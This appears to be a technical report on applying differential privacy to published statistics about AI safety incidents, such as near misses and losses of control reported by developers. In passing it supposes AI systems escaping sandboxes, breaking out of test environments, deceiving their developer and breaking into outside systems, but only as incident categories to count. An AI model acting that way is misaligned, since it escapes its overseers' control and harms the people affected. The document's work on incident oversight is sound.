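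Incident-level protection suits some data. Kenthapadi and Tran chose the equivalent for LinkedIn to hide any single action by a member, such as a click on an advertisement, because one click can be all that a member wants to keep secret. A developer more often wants to keep its record over a year secret, such as how many times its models broke out of a test environment and whether that number is rising.

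Near and Darais recommend protecting everything one user contributed as the default, and the equivalent here is developer-level protection. Their draft discusses individuals, but the abstract of the final version, by Near and colleagues, refers to privacy loss to "entities", a term that fits companies better. The formula is the same for both. To protect a developer's whole record, the custodian has to cap the number of incidents it counts for each developer and scale the noise to that cap, which makes the statistics considerably less accurate.

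A custodian could choose a unit in between, such as one developer's incidents in one month, but this would give weaker protection to a developer with incidents in many months. Google's Environmental Insights Explorer, which publishes statistics on how people travel, protects each user's data for one week at epsilon 2, according to the blog *Ted is writing things*. For someone who appears in the data every week, the weekly guarantees add up to an epsilon of as much as 104 over a year. Near and Darais warn that a monthly limit on contributions doesn't protect an activity that happens every month. A developer whose agents repeatedly escape their sandboxes would have this problem.

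Group privacy also limits what the public can learn about the whole industry. With six developers and developer-level protection at epsilon 0.1, any result is at most e^0.6, or 1.8, times as likely if all six had incidents as if none did. A reader who initially thought these two cases equally likely could become at most 65% confident that all six had incidents, whatever statistic the custodian published. At epsilon 1 the limit is 99.8%. An epsilon of 0.1 is therefore too strict for the custodian to publish anything of much use about an industry of this size.

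### Three regulators and one set of incidents

Suppose California, New York and Illinois each publish a total that includes the same incident, with incident-level protection at epsilon 1 and independently drawn noise. Under the composition rule, the epsilons add up, so the incident has a combined epsilon of 3. An outsider who started out 50% sure that the incident was counted could become 73% sure from one state's figure and 95% sure from all three. This happens because independent errors tend to cancel out, so the average of three noisy figures is usually closer to the truth than any one of them.

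Küchler and colleagues give a similar example with two machine learning models. If an attack on either model alone gives 75% confidence that a person's data is in both, both attacks together give 90%. Each attack multiplies the odds by 3, so two attacks raise even odds to 9 to 1, or 90%.

The states could keep the combined epsilon at 1 by taking a third each, but the noise in every state's total would then be three times as large. They could also publish one joint total. Either plan requires an agreement, and if an exchange such as SAFE later published its own totals from the same incidents, it would use more of the privacy budget. The states would also have to agree on which unit to protect. If California protected incidents and New York protected developers, nobody could calculate a combined epsilon for developers without knowing how many incidents a single developer might have in California's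 file.

LinkedIn had a version of this problem within one company, because an advertiser could ask for the same count repeatedly and average away the noise. Kenthapadi and Tran solved this by calculating the noise from the question and a secret key, so the same question always gets the same noise. Three states could share a key too, but only if their files were identical. If California had nine incidents and New York had eight, and both added the same +1.08, a reader could subtract one published total from the other and learn that the true counts differed by exactly 1. A corrected edition of an old table carries the same risk, so the custodian has to draw fresh noise for it and count the extra epsilon.

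Epsilons don't add up when each figure covers different records. If a table sorts incidents into types and each incident belongs to only one type, adding an incident changes only one row, so incident-level protection at epsilon 1 for every row is also epsilon 1 for the whole table. An incident that qualifies under two branches of California's definition would appear in two rows, so its total epsilon would be 2. Similarly, if an incident appears in only one yearly report, only that report's epsilon counts for it. For a developer that reports every year, ten yearly reports with developer-level protection at epsilon 1 add up to epsilon 10.

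The same arithmetic applies to the four loss of control totals that revealed all six developers' answers in the earlier example. Developers A, C and D each belong to three of the four groups, counting the group of all developers, so one developer can change the four totals by a combined 3. For developer-level protection at epsilon 1, the custodian has to add noise of scale 3 to each total. A reader can then no longer work out the developers' answers with certainty. However, the true totals are only 3, 2, 2 and 2, and the noise shifts a total by more than 2 about half the time.

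### Later processing and exact figures

Once the custodian has added the noise, nobody can weaken the guarantee by doing calculations on the published figure alone. Any such calculation sorts the possible figures into groups, and the definition already covers every group of results. The custodian can therefore round 10.08 to 10, replace a negative count with zero, or adjust the rows of a table so that they add up. If Developer A subtracts its own six incidents from 10.08, it gets about 4 for its rivals, when the true number is 3.

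Processing the noisy figures can still make them less accurate. If a category had no incidents and the noise has a scale of 1, replacing negative results with zero produces an average published count of 0.5. The guarantee fails if the custodian consults the raw file again. If an official sees that the noise has turned 9 into 13, decides this is too far off and draws again, the official has used the true count a second time, and the original epsilon no longer applies.

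Exact figures published beside the noisy ones cause more trouble. Suppose a custodian adds noise to each row of a table of incident types, with epsilon 1 per row, but publishes the exact total of 15. An outsider who knows about 14 incidents then knows for certain that there is another. The noise in the rows still limits what the outsider can learn about its type. But moving an incident from one row to another changes two figures, so the epsilon that protects its type is 2. An outsider who initially thought two types equally likely can become as much as 88% confident in one of them.

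Sources give different accounts of how publishing exact figures affects the privacy of a noisy release from the same data. Near and Darais write that the exact figures do not weaken the noisy release's guarantee, although the noise does not protect the exact figures. Cho and Awan (2024), in *Formal Privacy Guarantees with Invariant Statistics*, consider the two releases together. An exact total rules out every file with a different total, including the neighbors that have one incident more or fewer, so the usual comparison between neighbors no longer describes what a reader can find out. Cho and Awan applied this reasoning to the 2020 US census, which published state populations exactly and many other counts with noise, and concluded that the protection was weaker than advertised. I think their account is more useful to a developer, which has to consider everything a reader can see, not just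 the noisy table.

If a custodian adds a row for "false information sent to a police force" only after the first such case, the row's heading reveals that a case exists, no matter how much noise is in the count. The custodian should set the rows in advance and publish a noisy count for every one, including those with no incidents. The four branches of California's definition would be a reasonable starting list.

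### Looser versions

Some versions of differential privacy relax the original definition in exchange for better accuracy. The best known adds a second number, delta:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Delta allows rare results that epsilon alone would not, so it has to be very small. Near and Darais give the example of a method that picks one person from a file of *n* people and publishes that person's data in full. This method can meet the looser definition, which includes delta, if delta is greater than 1/*n*. In a file of 20 incidents, a delta of 0.06 would therefore allow the custodian to publish one complete incident report. A delta of 0.00001 is a common choice when comparing guarantees.

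The looser versions allow Gaussian noise, which follows a bell curve and helps when one developer can affect many figures. If a developer can change each of 16 figures by 1, Laplace noise has to scale with the sum of the changes, 16, while Gaussian noise scales with the square root of the sum of their squares, which is 4. Other constants also affect the amount of noise, so the improvement isn't simply fourfold. Near and Darais see no significant gain from any of these versions when a custodian releases only a few statistics, so a custodian publishing a short yearly table of incidents could keep the original definition.

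Developers that compare guarantees should also check delta. Near and Darais show that the same guarantee can be stated as epsilon 1.45 with a delta of 0.01, or as epsilon 4.39 with a far smaller delta. Some looser versions of differential privacy also protect groups less well. Zero-concentrated differential privacy uses a parameter called rho instead of epsilon, and Küchler and colleagues note that its privacy loss grows with the square of the group's size. A developer with ten incidents would therefore have 100 times the rho of a single incident.

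### What remains exposed

Noise protects only the published figures. The custodian still holds the names, dates and descriptions, and anyone who obtains them through a subpoena, a leak or a hack sees them without noise. Near and Darais write that a breach of the raw data completely nullifies the guarantee, and they advise custodians to store such data under strict access controls or not keep it at all. The noise must also stay secret. Someone who learned that the noise was +1.08 could subtract it from the published 10.08 and recover the true count of 9.

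Differential privacy also doesn't stop readers from drawing conclusions about the whole industry and applying them to one company. Dwork and colleagues use the example of Alice, a smoker. If a study finds that smoking is linked to lung disease, a reader may conclude that Alice is at high risk, but would have concluded the same if she had not taken part. A noisy total could similarly show that agents with live internet access often break into outside systems. An insurer might then charge more to every developer that gives its agents such access, including one that has never had an incident. The higher premium wouldn't violate the guarantee.

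Noise cannot protect incidents that a developer has already disclosed, and readers can subtract these from a noisy total to get a better estimate for the other developers. Under developer-level protection, the others keep their full guarantee, because epsilon limits what the release can reveal about each developer even to a reader who knows every other developer's records.

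## How much noise does it take to hide a developer?

Suppose ten developers, A to J, report near misses to one custodian every quarter. The custodian counts at most 20 near misses per developer, a limit called the cap. In the first quarter, the developers report 20, 17, 15, 12, 10, 8, 7, 5, 4 and 2, for a total of 100 and an average of ten each. These numbers are invented, and the noise levels that follow are calculated from them, not published findings.

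At epsilon 1, the custodian needs 20 times as much noise to hide a developer as to hide an incident:

| Step | Incident-level protection | Developer-level protection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sensitivity (the most that one incident, or one developer, can change the total) | 1 | 20 |
| Noise scale (sensitivity ÷ epsilon) | 1 | 20 |
| Standard deviation (1.41 × scale) | 1.4 | 28 |
| 95% of noise falls within | ±3 | ±60 |

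The random draw that turned 9 incidents into 10.08 in the earlier example would turn this total of 100 into 101 under incident-level protection and 122 under developer-level protection. A reader who sees 122 can conclude only that the true total is probably between 62 and 182.

With the smaller noise, A's 20 near misses would have a combined epsilon of 20. To lower that to 1, the custodian would have to protect each incident at epsilon 0.05, which takes the same amount of noise as developer-level protection.

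### More developers help, but more incidents don't

The noise for any number of developers follows from a formula for a private average. Kamath, Mouzakis and colleagues (2023), in *A Bias-Accuracy-Privacy Trilemma for Statistical Estimation*, describe the usual method, which is to limit each value to a fixed range, take the average and add Laplace noise. The variance of that noise is 2 × range² ÷ (epsilon² × number of values²). Here the range runs from zero to the cap. Taking the square root and dividing by the average count gives the noise as a share of the total:

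relative noise = √2 × cap ÷ (epsilon × number of developers × average count)

For the ten developers, this is 1.41 × 20 ÷ (1 × 10 × 10), or 28%. If the cap is always twice the average count, the rule simplifies to 2.83 ÷ (epsilon × number of developers):

| Developers | Epsilon 0.5 | Epsilon 1 | Epsilon 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 94% | 47% | 16% |
| 10 | 57% | 28% | 9% |
| 20 | 28% | 14% | 5% |
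| 29 | 20% | 9.8% | 3% |

At epsilon 1, the noise falls below 10% of the total only when there are at least 29 developers. With ten developers, the custodian could bring the noise below 10% by raising epsilon to 3, but the protection would be much weaker.

Under the simplified rule, the noise as a share of the total does not depend on the number of incidents. If every developer reported ten times as many near misses, the total would be 1,000, but the cap would have to rise to 200, which would raise the standard deviation of the noise to 283, still 28% of the total.

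*Differentially Private Confidence Intervals for Relative Risk and Odds Ratio* (Shoham and Ligett, 2026) studies comparisons of event rates between two groups, such as patients who did and did not receive a drug. It finds that as counts grow, the error from privacy noise shrinks faster than the error from chance, so the noise matters mainly when counts are so small that the comparison would have been unreliable without it. But the analysis protects one person's outcome, which can change a count by at most 1. With developer-level protection, the noise grows along with the counts, so this finding doesn't apply.

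Similarly, *Access Denied* (2025) found that noisy statistics for auditing algorithms were reliable at an epsilon of about 0.5 with a sample of 1,000 records. The comparable sample size in the near-miss example is ten, because the custodian is protecting ten developers, no matter how many reports they file.

Extra developers help only if they report a reasonable number of incidents. The alliance behind SAFE has more than 120 organizations. If 120 of them reported and the cap were twice the average count, the noise would fall to 2.4% of the total. But if they reported 240 near misses in total and the custodian set the cap at 40 to fit the highest count, the cap would be 20 times the average. The noise would then be 24% of the total, not much better than with ten developers. A custodian that wants less noise needs many companies with similar counts, and the AI industry may not have them.

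### Choosing the cap

A low cap reduces the noise but leaves out real incidents. Amin, Kulesza and colleagues (2019), in *Bounding User Contributions*, worked out this trade-off for a sum. The average error is at most the noise scale (cap ÷ epsilon) plus everything the cap cuts off. They also showed that the true average error is at least half of this limit, so it is a fair guide. For the ten developers at epsilon 1:

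| Cap | Near misses left out | Average size of the noise | Upper limit on the average error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 54 | 5 | 59 |
| 9 (the median) | 29 | 9 | 38 |
| 15 | 7 | 15 | 22 |
| 17 | 3 | 17 | 20 |
| 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 40 | 0 | 40 | 40 |

The lowest limit comes from setting the cap at the kth-largest developer count, where k is 1 divided by epsilon, rounded up. At epsilon 1, this is the largest count, 20. A cap of 17 does equally well, because each step from 17 to 20 adds one unit of noise and restores one near miss. At epsilon 0.5, the cap is the second-largest count, 17. At epsilon 0.1, it is the tenth-largest, 2, which would leave out 80 of the 100 near misses.

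Some practitioners use the median as the cap, but Amin and colleagues show that no fixed percentile works well at every epsilon. In their tests on 20 million movie ratings from 138,000 people, a fixed percentile either cut off too many ratings or let in too much noise, depending on epsilon.

The bias from a cap is harder to deal with than the noise. With a cap of 15, the published total would be 7 too low on average, and this would repeat every quarter if the counts didn't change. Averaging several quarters would reduce the noise but not the bias. Kamath and colleagues proved that no private method can have low bias, low error and low privacy loss for all kinds of data.

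*Algorithms for bounding contribution for histogram estimation under user-level privacy* (2022) suggests that a custodian could correct the bias by making assumptions about how contributions are distributed. For example, the custodian could assume that developers' counts follow a certain curve and estimate how much of the curve lies above the cap. The estimate would probably be worst when one developer's count suddenly departs from its usual pattern.

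### A surge at one company

Suppose the next quarter's total rises by 40, in one of two ways:

| What happens | True total | Total after a cap of 20, before noise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A goes from 20 to 60, and the others don't change | 140 | 100 |
| Every developer reports four more than before | 140 | 135 |

The cap preserves most of an industry-wide increase but removes A's surge entirely. For a regulator, the surge may be more urgent, since it could mean that A's newest model is unsafe. *Practical Considerations for Differential Privacy* (Amin, Kulesza and Vassilvitskii, 2024) similarly notes that, in general, a strict cap cuts off the tail, where the data may be "most anomalous or interesting".

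Raising the cap to 60 would count all of A's near misses, but it would also raise the standard deviation of the noise to 85, about twice the size of the surge. A better method wouldn't help, because the surge is part of A's record, which the custodian promised to hide. The custodian could vary the guarantee with firm size, but the largest developers would then get weaker protection.

So the public can't have both a clear warning about one company and strong developer-level protection for that company. A regulator that holds the original reports would still see the surge.

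### Why the custodian can't look up the best cap

At epsilon 1, the best cap is the largest count, which the custodian can look up. But readers need to know the noise scale to interpret the figures, and the cap determines that scale. If the custodian set the cap at the largest count each quarter and published it, the change from 20 to 60 would reveal the surge exactly.

Keeping the cap secret wouldn't fully solve this. A published total of 400 would be nearly impossible with a cap of 20 but only unlikely with a cap of 60, so a reader who saw it could infer that the cap had risen. Amin and colleagues (2024) write that the formal guarantee no longer holds if an analyst derives the cap from the data without a differentially private method. The same applies if the analyst picks a "reasonable" number after working with the reports.

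The simplest solution is to fix the cap before the reports arrive, using public information about how often such events happen. The custodian would have little information in the first year and might choose badly. It could revise the cap later, but only using public information or figures it had already published with noise.

The other solution is to spend part of the privacy budget on choosing a cap. *Click Without Compromise* (2024) does this for online advertising, using a private algorithm to estimate a percentile of users' contributions each day. This approach works poorly with ten contributors. Suppose the custodian spends epsilon 0.5 on a standard version of the algorithm, allows any cap from 0 to 100, and aims for the second-largest count, 17. About 87% of the time, the algorithm would return a cap of 20 or more, with every value from 20 to 100 equally likely. The typical cap would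 be about three times as high as necessary, and only half the budget would be left for the total.

A cap also works only if the custodian knows which reports come from the same company. If two subsidiaries of A filed under different names, each would get its own cap of 20. A could then change the total by 40, and its epsilon would be 2 instead of 1. Amin and colleagues (2024) describe the same problem with web cookies, where a person who often clears their cookies looks like several people and gets less protection. The custodian therefore needs to keep company identities attached to the reports, even though deleting those identities would be safer.

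### Counting developers instead of incidents

The custodian can avoid the cap by publishing how many developers had at least one event of a given type. One developer can change this number by at most 1, so developer-level protection at epsilon 1 needs noise with a standard deviation of only 1.4. If six of the ten developers reported a loss of control, whole-number noise would produce a published figure of 5, 6 or 7 about 80% of the time.

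The noise is small, but it makes low counts imprecise. If only three developers reported a loss of control, the noise would be 47% of the true figure. A better method for adding noise wouldn't change much. *Differentially Private Consistent Release of Counting Queries* (Rassouli and Varasteh, 2026) derives the highest possible chance of publishing the exact number when the result must stay within its possible range. For a number from 0 to 10, the formula gives 46.4% at epsilon 1, and ordinary whole-number noise achieves 46.2%.

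Their main example of an optimal method would also be a poor choice for incident reports. It treats the possible numbers as a circle, so 10 is next to 0. If no developer had lost control of a model, it would publish "10" as often as "1", about 17% of the time each. It counts as optimal because the measure used in the proof depends only on whether the published number is right, not on how far off it is. Other methods do equally well by this measure and make such large errors less often.

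The bigger drawback of counting developers is that it ignores how many incidents each one had. All ten developers in the example reported at least one near miss, so the count can't go any higher. A higher threshold helps with common events. Five developers reported ten or more near misses, and if every developer reported four more, that count would rise to seven. The sensitivity is still 1 if the custodian sets the threshold in advance. For rare and serious events, "at least one" is probably the better threshold, since even one loss of control at a developer matters.

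### Eight categories, or four quarters

These figures assume that the custodian publishes a single number. Suppose it instead publishes a count for each of eight categories, such as unauthorized access or deception of the developer, showing how many developers had at least one event. One developer could appear in all eight counts, so its data could change them by a total of 8. The noise added to each count then needs a scale of 8, which gives a standard deviation of 11.3, while the true count can only be between 0 and 10.

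Each category gets an epsilon of one eighth. By Rassouli and Varasteh's formula, the best method would then publish the right number 12.5% of the time, compared with 9% for picking a number from 0 to 10 at random.

Incident counts have the same problem. If the 100 near misses fell evenly into eight categories, each would have 12.5. Even if the custodian capped each developer's near misses at 20 across all categories, all 20 could be in one category, so each category's count would need noise with a standard deviation of 28, more than twice the count.

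The usual remedy is to limit how many categories one contributor can appear in. The Google system described in *Plume* (2022) keeps a random selection of each user's categories and discards the rest. With a limit of two, the standard deviation falls from 11.3 to 2.8. But a developer with events in all eight categories would have six categories discarded, so the statistics would most underrepresent the developers with the widest range of problems.

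Joseph and Yu (2023), in *Some Constructions of Private, Efficient, and Optimal K-Norm and Elliptic Gaussian Noise*, reduce the noise without discarding anything. Ordinary Laplace noise also protects against a change of 8 in one category, which can't happen when each developer counts at most once per category. Their method draws the noise for all the categories together and shapes it to the changes that are possible. The table gives the standard deviation in each category at epsilon 1, calculated from their description for developers that may appear in every category:

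| Categories | Laplace noise, budget split evenly | Joseph and Yu's method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 5.7 | 2.6 |
| 8 | 11.3 | 4.3 |

This is a large improvement, but eight categories are still too many. If every number from 0 to 10 were equally likely, a custodian that always published "5" would have a typical error of 3.2, lower than the 4.3 with eight categories. Two categories seem workable, and four might give a rough picture, which would be enough for each branch of California's definition to have its own category. Gaussian noise is another option for tables like this, but *Differentially private ratio statistics* (2025) found that it did worse than Laplace noise in small samples.

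Merging categories loses detail, so the custodian has to decide which distinctions matter. *What Unlinked Aggregates Still Prove* (2026) reached a similar conclusion when comparing ranking algorithms from noisy counts. The uncertainty grew with the number of published categories, so fewer categories were better unless the detail lost by merging hurt the comparison more than the lower uncertainty helped it.

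Publishing less often helps in the same way. Suppose each developer gets an epsilon of 1 for a whole year. If the custodian publishes four quarterly totals of 100, each total gets an epsilon of 0.25, and its noise has a standard deviation of 113. If the custodian instead publishes one yearly total of 400 with a cap of 80, the standard deviation is still 113, which is only 28% of the total. Adding up the four quarterly figures would give a yearly total with a standard deviation of 57%.

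### Newer methods for small counts

Several recent methods make noisy tables more accurate, but they mostly address problems other than having too few contributors. *Private Count Release* (Rogers 2024) removes the need to limit how many categories a contributor appears in, so it would not have to discard data as *Plume* does. But it publishes only categories with enough contributors to clear a threshold. With eight categories, epsilon 1 for this step and a delta of one in a million, the threshold is about 17 contributors, so an industry of ten developers would usually get an empty table. The smallest dataset in Rogers's tests had 341 users.

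Replacing negative counts with zero tends to produce too many zeros, so a reader would overestimate how many categories had no incidents. Kohli and Laskowski (2026) correct this bias in *Preserving Target Distributions With Differentially Private Count Mechanisms*. In a test on homicide counts for 3,136 US counties at an epsilon of 0.48, their method reduced the error in the overall distribution of counts by 74%, while the average error per county rose only from 1.27 to 1.32. The method needs many categories so that their errors balance out, and a table with eight rows has too few.

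*Differential Privacy Guarantees in Small Area Estimation* (2026) shows that some estimates for small regions protect survey respondents without added noise. The protection comes from publishing a random draw from a statistical model instead of the model's best estimate, and the strength of the protection depends mainly on the survey's sampling weights. A custodian of mandatory incident reports has no survey sample, so it couldn't use the result directly. It could publish random draws from its own model, but these would bring back some of the error it was trying to avoid.

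*PREM* (2025) aims for errors proportional to the count, which would suit rare events. But no private method can make the error small for a count of one developer, because a reader must not be able to tell one from zero with much confidence.

At low epsilons, better methods can do little to improve the accuracy of a private average. *Bounding User Contributions for User-Level Differentially Private Mean Estimation* (2025) derives the way of limiting contributions that minimizes worst-case error. With ten contributors and an epsilon below 0.2, this method replaces every value with the midpoint of the allowed range, so the published average no longer depends on the data.

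## Could a regulator still detect a trend?

A regulator that holds the original reports can look for a trend in the exact counts. Anyone who sees only the published totals has to separate a real change from the noise the custodian added and from chance, which would make near misses rise and fall from quarter to quarter even if safety stayed the same.

The ten developers in the earlier example reported a total of 100 near misses in a quarter, with each developer's count capped at 20. The detection figures below are calculated from invented counts like these and are not published findings.

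### How large must a rise be?

If near misses happen independently at a constant average rate, the number per quarter follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. A quarterly total that averages 100 then has a standard deviation of 10, and the difference between two such totals has a standard deviation of √200, or about 14.1.

Suppose a reader raises an alarm only when a rise is so large that chance alone would produce it 5% of the time. This is a one-sided 5% test, and it sets the limit at 1.645 standard deviations, or about 23 near misses. A real increase of 23 would pass the limit only half the time. To pass it 80% of the time, a common target, the increase has to be larger by another 0.842 standard deviations. With noise in both totals, the formula is:

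rise = 1.645 × √(200 + 2v) + 0.842 × √(200 + rise + 2v)

Here v is the variance of the noise in one quarter's total, which is 2 × scale² for Laplace noise. The rise appears on both sides because a higher average also brings more chance variation, so solving for it takes a few rounds of trial and error.

| Published data | Noise variance per quarter | Rise that triggers an alarm | Rise found 80% of the time |
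| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact totals | 0 | 23.3 | 36% |
| Incident-level protection, epsilon 1 | 2 | 23.5 | 37% |
| Developer-level protection, epsilon 3 per quarter | 89 | 32.0 | 49% |
| Developer-level protection, epsilon 1 per quarter | 800 | 69.8 | 107% |
| Developer-level protection, epsilon 1 for four quarters | 12,800 | 264.2 | 400% |

Incident-level protection barely affects the ability to detect a trend here. Developer-level protection at epsilon 1 makes the test useless. Ten developers capped at 20 each can never total more than 200, so the visible rise can't exceed 100%, and the last two rows require more than that. The formula approximates Laplace noise with a bell curve. Using the true Laplace distribution lowers the last two figures to about 103% and 382%, which are still above the 100% limit.

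The cap hides a rise well before the total reaches 200. If every developer's near misses doubled, five developers would be at the cap and the counted total would rise from 100 to only 152. At epsilon 1 per quarter, the test would detect this doubling about a third of the time. At epsilon 3 per quarter, it would detect the doubling more than 80% of the time, but the four quarters would add up to an epsilon of 12 for the year.

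With exact data, comparing whole years instead of quarters lowers the smallest detectable rise from 36% to 18%. It helps little under developer-level protection because the noise grows along with the total. At epsilon 1 per year, the smallest detectable rise is still about 100%. Having more developers would help, since with 23 of them, the same average count and the same cap, the test could detect a 50% rise in the counted total at epsilon 1 per quarter.

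Publishing the number of developers above a threshold avoids the large cap, but with only ten developers, that count can't rise much. In the example, five developers reported ten or more near misses. At epsilon 1 per quarter, the count would have to rise by about five for the test to detect the increase 80% of the time, so every remaining developer would have to cross the threshold.

### Three critical incidents a year

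Critical safety incidents in California will be much rarer than near misses. Suppose the long-run average is three a year. Replacing the 200 in the formula with 6 gives these results:

| Published data | Yearly average found 80% of the time |
| --- | --- |
| Exact totals | about 10 |
| Incident-level protection, epsilon 1 per year | about 12 |
| Developer-level protection, epsilon 1 per year, cap of 2 | about 16 |
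| Developer-level protection, epsilon 1 per year, cap of 5 | about 30 |

Critical incidents are so rare that their rate would have to more than triple before the test could reliably detect the change, even if the custodian added no noise.

The formula is rough for such small numbers, and the answer depends on how much the reader knows about earlier years. If the reader knows that the long-run average is three, a year with seven or more incidents would trigger an alarm, and the average would have to rise to about nine to give an 80% chance of such a year. If the reader has only one earlier year, with three incidents, a standard exact test would detect a rise only if the next year had at least ten. Allowing for chance in both years, the true average would have to reach 13 or 14 for the same 80% chance of detection.

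Waiting for more data helps only slowly. A reader with exact data who compared three years with the next three could detect a rise from three events a year to about seven, but only at the end of the sixth year. A regulator that reads the reports wouldn't need to wait, because one well-described loss of control can justify an investigation even though it can't establish a trend.

### Keeping a running total

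Regulators and researchers may want a running total that the custodian updates every quarter. With incident-level protection, the simplest method is to add up the noisy quarterly totals. Each incident belongs to one quarter, so each quarterly total can have noise of scale 1 at epsilon 1. After seven quarters, the running total's noise has a standard deviation of 1.41 × √7, or 3.7.

The binary tree method is designed for much longer series. Dwork, Naor and colleagues (2010), in *Differential Privacy Under Continual Observation*, and Chan, Shi and Song (2010) introduced it independently. Instead of adding noise to every quarter separately, the custodian adds it to blocks of different lengths. For seven quarters, the blocks are:

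| Block length | Quarters in each block |
| --- | --- |
| One quarter | 1; 3; 5; 7 |
| Two quarters | 1–2; 5–6 |
| Four quarters | 1–4 |

The custodian can build any running total from at most three blocks. For instance, the total after seven quarters is the sum of the blocks for quarters 1–4, quarters 5–6 and quarter 7. An incident in the first quarter affects three blocks, so each block needs noise of scale 3. The standard deviation after seven quarters is 1.41 × 3 × √3, or 7.3, about twice as large as with simple addition.

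The tree's advantage appears only over many periods, because doubling the length of the series adds only one block to the longest sum. With 2^k − 1 periods, the variance at the end is 2k³ for the tree and 2 × (2^k − 1) for simple addition. The tree first has the lower variance at k = 10, or 1,023 periods. That is almost three years of daily figures or 20 years of weekly ones, so the tree does not help a custodian that publishes quarterly.

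Dwork and colleagues proved that, with probability 1 − β, every running total over T periods is within 4 × log(1/β) × (log T)^2.5 ÷ epsilon of the truth. For 1,024 periods, epsilon 1 and a 5% chance of failure, this limit is about 3,800, using base 2 for log T. That is larger than any possible count, because their model allows at most one event per period. A custodian therefore couldn't quote the limit as a useful margin of error, although typical errors are far smaller, with a standard deviation of around 50.

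Later analysis of the same method showed that the largest error grows only as (log T)² ÷ epsilon. *The Binary Tree Mechanism is Optimal for Differentially Private Continual Counting* (Bairaktari, Dahl and Larsen, 2026) and *Tight Lower Bounds for Differentially Private Continual Counting* (Harrison and Leeman, 2026) both prove that no method can improve on this rate without weakening the original definition of differential privacy, even if the custodian has the whole series in advance. Harrison and Leeman also extend the limit to the looser definition when delta is very small. No method can stop the error from growing, but better designs can still reduce it by a constant factor, which matters in practice.

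For series with few events, Bairaktari and colleagues describe methods whose error never needs to exceed the number of events, but a custodian can achieve that by publishing zero every time. With three critical incidents, the total of the published zeros is never wrong by more than three, while the noise in a seven-quarter total at epsilon 1 has a standard deviation of 3.7. Harrison and Leeman show that publishing only zeros is as accurate as any method, up to a constant factor, when the number of periods times epsilon is small enough, even though the zeros give readers no information about incidents.

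All of this assumes that each protected party contributes to only one period. A developer that reports 20 near misses in each of seven quarters can change the tree's seven blocks by a total of 240, but seven separate quarterly totals by only 140. Protecting a developer's reports across the whole series therefore requires more noise per figure with the tree than with separate quarterly totals.

Dwork and colleagues also give a general way to protect someone's whole history in repeated releases, which works best for figures that change rarely and by small amounts. One candidate is the number of developers that have ever reported a loss of control. Each developer enters this count only once, so hiding that entry hides its entire contribution. At epsilon 1 for all seven quarters, simply adding up the noisy quarterly counts would again give noise with a standard deviation of 3.7, on a total that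 can't exceed ten. The total also can't fall, so it could never show an improvement.

### Publishing the date of a change

A custodian could publish no totals at all and announce only when the rate of incidents seems to have changed. Cummings, Krehbiel and colleagues (2018), in *Differentially Private Change-Point Detection*, developed the first private methods for this. The version for past data has four steps:

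1. Assume one probability distribution for the data before the change, P0, and another for the data after it, P1.
2. Give each possible date k a score, ℓ(k), equal to the sum of log(P1(x) ÷ P0(x)) over all observations x from that date on. A high score means that the later data fit P1 better.
3. Add Laplace noise to every score, with a scale of A ÷ epsilon, where A is the most that one observation can change a score.
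4. Publish the date with the highest noisy score, and keep the scores secret.

Since the custodian publishes only the winning date, the noise doesn't have to grow with the number of dates. The distance between the published date and the true one is, with probability 1 − β, less than the larger of these two numbers:

- (8A² ÷ C²) × ln(64 ÷ 3β)
- (4A ÷ (C × epsilon)) × ln(16 ÷ β)

C measures how different the two distributions are. In one test, the chance of an event in each observation jumped from 20% to 80%. For this change, at epsilon 1 and β = 5%, the formulas guarantee only that the estimated date is within about 540 observations of the true one. The test series had 200 observations, so any date in it would satisfy that guarantee. In simulations, the estimates were much more accurate than this, and the method performed well even at epsilons below 1, though accuracy declined as epsilon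 fell.

Collecting 200 quarterly totals, however, would take 50 years. The live version, which checks for a change as data arrive, needs even more. Cummings and colleagues found a window of 200 observations too short and used 700, with the change at observation 5,000. When the data followed a bell curve, even a window of 700 produced frequent false alarms at epsilons of 0.5 and 1. Deciding when to raise an alarm was hard, but once the method had raised a correct one, finding the date of the change was fairly easy.

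Daily counts would give a regulator 700 observations in less than two years, but a privacy guarantee that covers only one day's entry gives weak protection to a developer with incidents on many days.

The 2018 method also requires the custodian to know the distributions before and after the change, and a new reporting regime has no reliable baseline. *Privately detecting changes in unknown distributions* (Cummings, Krehbiel and colleagues, 2019) removed this requirement and applied its methods to changes in linear trends, which would suit an industry whose incident rate rises gradually. *The Structure of Optimal Private Tests for Simple Hypotheses* (2018) instead built a change detector from a private test between two distributions. The detector has the same accuracy guarantee for live data as for past data, but it still needs a series of observations that annual reports would take decades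 to provide.

If developers added noise themselves before sending in their data, detecting a trend would be even harder. Yadav, Cadir and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Locally Private Parametric Methods for Change-Point Detection*, using 2,000 observations whose average count rose from 1 to 4 halfway through. Their theory shows that at small epsilons the loss of accuracy grows as 1 ÷ epsilon². For long series, their lower bound implies that the margin of error on the date of the change is at least 2.3 times as wide at epsilon 1 as without privacy, and at least 8.3 times as wide at epsilon 0.5.

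One component of the live method by Cummings and colleagues looks more promising for developer-level protection. Each quarter, the custodian compares a noisy figure with a noisy limit and publishes only whether the figure is above it. All the "no alarm" results and the first alarm together use a single epsilon, even if the same developer reports every quarter. However, each comparison needs more noise. For near misses with a cap of 20 and epsilon 1, the limit needs noise of scale 40 and each quarterly total needs noise of scale 80. The combined standard deviation is 126, which is larger than the biggest rise the cap allows.

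Counting affected developers instead lowers the combined standard deviation of the noise to 6.3, which is still too much for an industry of ten developers. Over eight quarters, the method's standard guarantee, with a 5% chance of failure, requires the true number to be about 46 developers above or below the limit. An exchange with several hundred reporting members might be able to use this method.

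### Incidents per what?

A rising count can mean that AI systems have become less safe or that people use them more. If near misses rise from 100 to 140 while agents' working hours rise from 10 million to 20 million, the rate falls from 10 to 7 per million hours. Each hour of use has become safer, though the higher count still matters to anyone who has to deal with the consequences.

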